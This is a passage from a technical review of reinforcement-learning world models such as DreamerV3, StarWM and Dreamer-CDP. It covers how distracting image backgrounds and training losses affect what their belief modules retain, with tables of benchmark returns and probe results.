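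On the tasks with shrunken objects, R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and the other agents tested, though it did only about as well as they did on 20 ordinary tasks. Morihira and colleagues published the shrunken-object results as learning curves, without numerical scores. They also hid parts of the image to see what each policy responded to. In the arm task, R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the target, while the other policies responded to more diffuse areas.

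Reward-prediction and value gradients reached the world models of both R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3, so the comparison suggests that a pixel loss can make a world model miss information about the task even when task gradients are present. It does not show that R2-Dreamer would find the target with those gradients blocked. An agent with neither a decoder nor a replacement for it did poorly on the ordinary tasks, so the other gradients are not enough by themselves.

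### Large backgrounds that don't matter

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) designed a background that is intricate, useless and completely predictable. It is a 16 × 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The time step and the agent's last action determine which of 2,500 grids appears.

In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, DreamerV3's return fell from 521 with the normal background to 158 with the grids. Its reconstructions showed the grids accurately, but the cheetah was blurred or missing. The return of DrQ-v2, an agent that learns its image encoder from task gradients, fell only from 736 to 565. Hutson and colleagues write DreamerV3's world-model loss with a reward-prediction term but no policy or value loss. The blocked module therefore did much worse here than the end-to-end one, even though it was trained to predict reward. The two agents differ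 in many other ways, though, including whether they have a world model.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, used natural video as the background. Their agent, StarWM, uses a modified version of DreamerV3's encoder and decoder. Four attention maps select features from an 8 × 8 grid over the image, and these features enter the belief module. A separate network without memory encodes the whole image to help the decoder redraw the rest.

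A contrastive loss and an inverse-dynamics loss train the attention maps. The inverse-dynamics loss is for predicting the agent's action from the selected features before and after it. Stop-gradients prevent all other losses from updating the attention parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on two simulated robots, with a plain background and with a random video frame as the background at every step. The table gives average returns over three runs.

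| What trains the attention | Walker, plain | Walker, video | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two attention losses only (StarWM) | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 |
| All losses, no stop-gradients | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 |
| Gradients through the belief module only | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 |

Without the stop-gradients, the attention spread almost evenly over the image. The attention's entropy in the cheetah task with video was 4.15, close to the maximum of 4.16, compared with 0.15 for StarWM.

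These stop-gradients keep reconstruction and other world-model losses from altering the attention, so they are different from the ones that define blocked training. In all three versions, the world-model objective excludes policy and value losses, but reward prediction still trains the encoder and the belief module. Zhang and colleagues call StarWM reward-free because reward does not train its attention. The result shows that training on one predictive loss can damage what was learned from another, but it does not compare blocked with joint training.

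They also compared StarWM with other agents, including StarWM-R, a version in which reward prediction trains the attention too. All the agents in the next table learn to predict reward.

| Task and background | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, video in order | 327 | 936 | 905 | 857 |
| Walker, random frames | 517 | 158 | 851 | 873 |
| Cartpole, video in order | 160 | 652 | 309 | 771 |
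| Cartpole, random frames | 144 | 140 | 563 | 651 |
| Ball in cup, video in order | 118 | 359 | 114 | 304 |
| Ball in cup, random frames | 23 | 239 | 98 | 303 |

Morihira and colleagues had expected R2-Dreamer to cope with moving backgrounds, but it did so only when the video played in order, not when the frames were random. StarWM can be distracted by video played in order, because its contrastive loss favours anything that stays consistent within an episode and differs between episodes. Such a video fits that description as well as the robot does. In the cartpole task, StarWM's attention settled near the ends of the track instead of on the cart.

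Pixel reconstruction can work well even with a distracting background. When a two-link arm had to reach a fixed target in front of an ordered video, DreamerV3, which reconstructs pixels, scored 881, compared with 789 for StarWM-R and 391 for StarWM.

### What the distracted memories contain

Zhang and colleagues also built a test in which the reward is random noise, so predicting it cannot help. The agent changes the colour, shape and size of an object that covers between 1% and 21% of the image. At every step, the object jumps to a random position in front of a random video frame. A nonlinear probe identified the object's shape from DreamerV3's memory 69% of the time. After the model had imagined 15 further steps, this fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For StarWM, both figures were above 99%.

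With two objects in view, the probe identified the shape of the smaller one only 40% of the time from DreamerV3's memory, compared with about 99% from StarWM's. The DreamerV3 result resembles that of Guo and colleagues, whose modules failed to encode objects that took up little of the view.

In another version, each frame was drawn at random from a fixed set of 20. The probe identified the current frame from DreamerV3's memory 82% of the time and from StarWM's 5% of the time, which is chance. DreamerV3 kept this information because its loss includes reconstructing the current image. StarWM lost nothing useful for prediction, because the current frame had no bearing on the next one. In an ordered video, the current frame does help predict later ones, so a memory that leaves it out has discarded part of the belief state, even if that helps the policy.

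### Crafter without image reconstruction

Crafter is a simplified version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and unlocks achievements. Its main score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so unlocking a new one in 1% of episodes adds more to the score than raising an old one's success rate from 90% to 100%. Hauri and Zenke compared Dreamer-CDP, which predicts image encodings instead of pixels, with published results for DreamerV3 and with variants of their own agent.

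| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no gradients from reward prediction | 12.7% | Not tabulated |
| Dreamer-CDP, no prediction of encodings | 3.2% | Not tabulated |

Dreamer-CDP matched DreamerV3 on the main score (p = 0.10) but collected less reward, so whether dropping reconstruction hurt its performance depends on the measure.

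The full agent's world model received gradients from reward prediction. A version without those gradients, which is closer to a module trained on observations alone, kept 78% of the full agent's score. If Hauri and Zenke ran both versions seven times, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. According to a figure caption, the same test also removed value gradients, in which case the drop could come from losing either signal. Predicting encodings clearly mattered more than both.

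### Remedies that keep the block

Designers can make a belief module less sensitive to irrelevant detail without training it on policy or value losses. Each way of doing this affects what someone can find by inspecting the belief.

| Remedy | What the belief may lose | Rendering it as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Predict encodings | Whatever the encoder leaves out | Needs a separate decoder |
| Contrastive targets | Details not needed to recognise the right observation | Needs a separate decoder |
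| Mask the image | Everything outside the mask | Shows selected regions only |
| Predict the agent's action | Things the agent cannot affect | Needs a separate decoder |
| Predict reward as well | Details that compete with reward for capacity | Possible if the decoder stays |

Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder only to visualise Dreamer-CDP's memory, using a stop-gradient so that it wouldn't affect the agent's training. Such a decoder can recover only what the memory still contains, but it may fill gaps with details typical of its training images, so a sharp picture doesn't prove that the agent has a detailed belief.

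Predicting encodings instead of pixels doesn't always solve the distraction problem. In *Contrastive World Models* (2026), a contrastive loss on patches of future images did much better with natural video backgrounds than either reconstructing pixels or predicting encodings produced by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The agent that predicted encodings stayed close to random performance.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) masks each new image before encoding it, using the previous belief to choose which patches to keep, and its decoder reconstructs only those patches. The agent matched DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and beat it on tasks with distractions. But if the mask fully hides a region, no later decoder or probe can recover what was there.

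Hutson and colleagues reduce the weight of irrelevant pixels without hiding them. They measure how strongly each pixel affects the policy's action, average the result over each object in the image, and use these averages to weight the reconstruction loss. A region with no effect keeps a tenth of the normal weight, so the decoder is still trained to reconstruct it. The policy loss does not update the world model, but the policy influences what the model learns through these weights. With the coloured grids, this agent's return was 383, compared with DreamerV3's 158. Much of the gain may come from another change, which discourages the image encoder from storing the last action, since that change alone gave a return of 324.

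An inverse-dynamics loss makes an encoder keep what the agent can control. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder without reward by combining a self-predictive loss with an inverse-dynamics loss, which also prevents collapse. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, the encoder ignored the random one. In a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, planning with this model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the same design with a different safeguard against collapse.

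When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a separate decoder, its images were of limited use for inspecting what the encoder represented. If the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it, the decoder drew a blob, the average of all the triangle's orientations. Their encoder also reads one frame at a time, so it cannot represent velocity and is not a full belief module.

Predicting reward helps when something matters but the agent cannot control it directly, such as the arm's target or the ball in the cup. StarWM-R did better than StarWM in both cases with ordered video. The drawback is that the belief then depends partly on one particular reward.

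Keeping irrelevant information separate is better for inspection than deleting it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the encoding into a part the agent can control and a part it cannot, and reports more robust results than with the usual inverse-dynamics loss. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) separate the two when reading the model's forecasts. They added as many as 30 flickering cells that the agent could not affect to a small grid world without reward. The average distance between the forecasts for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while the predictive loss kept improving. A probe could still recover the effect of the action from the encoding.

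Their remedy is to subtract the average forecast over all actions. If the model predicts that a feature will change by 4 when the agent moves left and by 6 when it moves right, the average is 5, and the subtraction leaves −1 and +1. The shared change of 5, which includes anything the flickering cells contribute, cancels out. The method works on a frozen model and removes nothing from its memory, so an inspector can still look for the background there. It fails when the distraction depends on the action, as in Hutson and colleagues' coloured grids.
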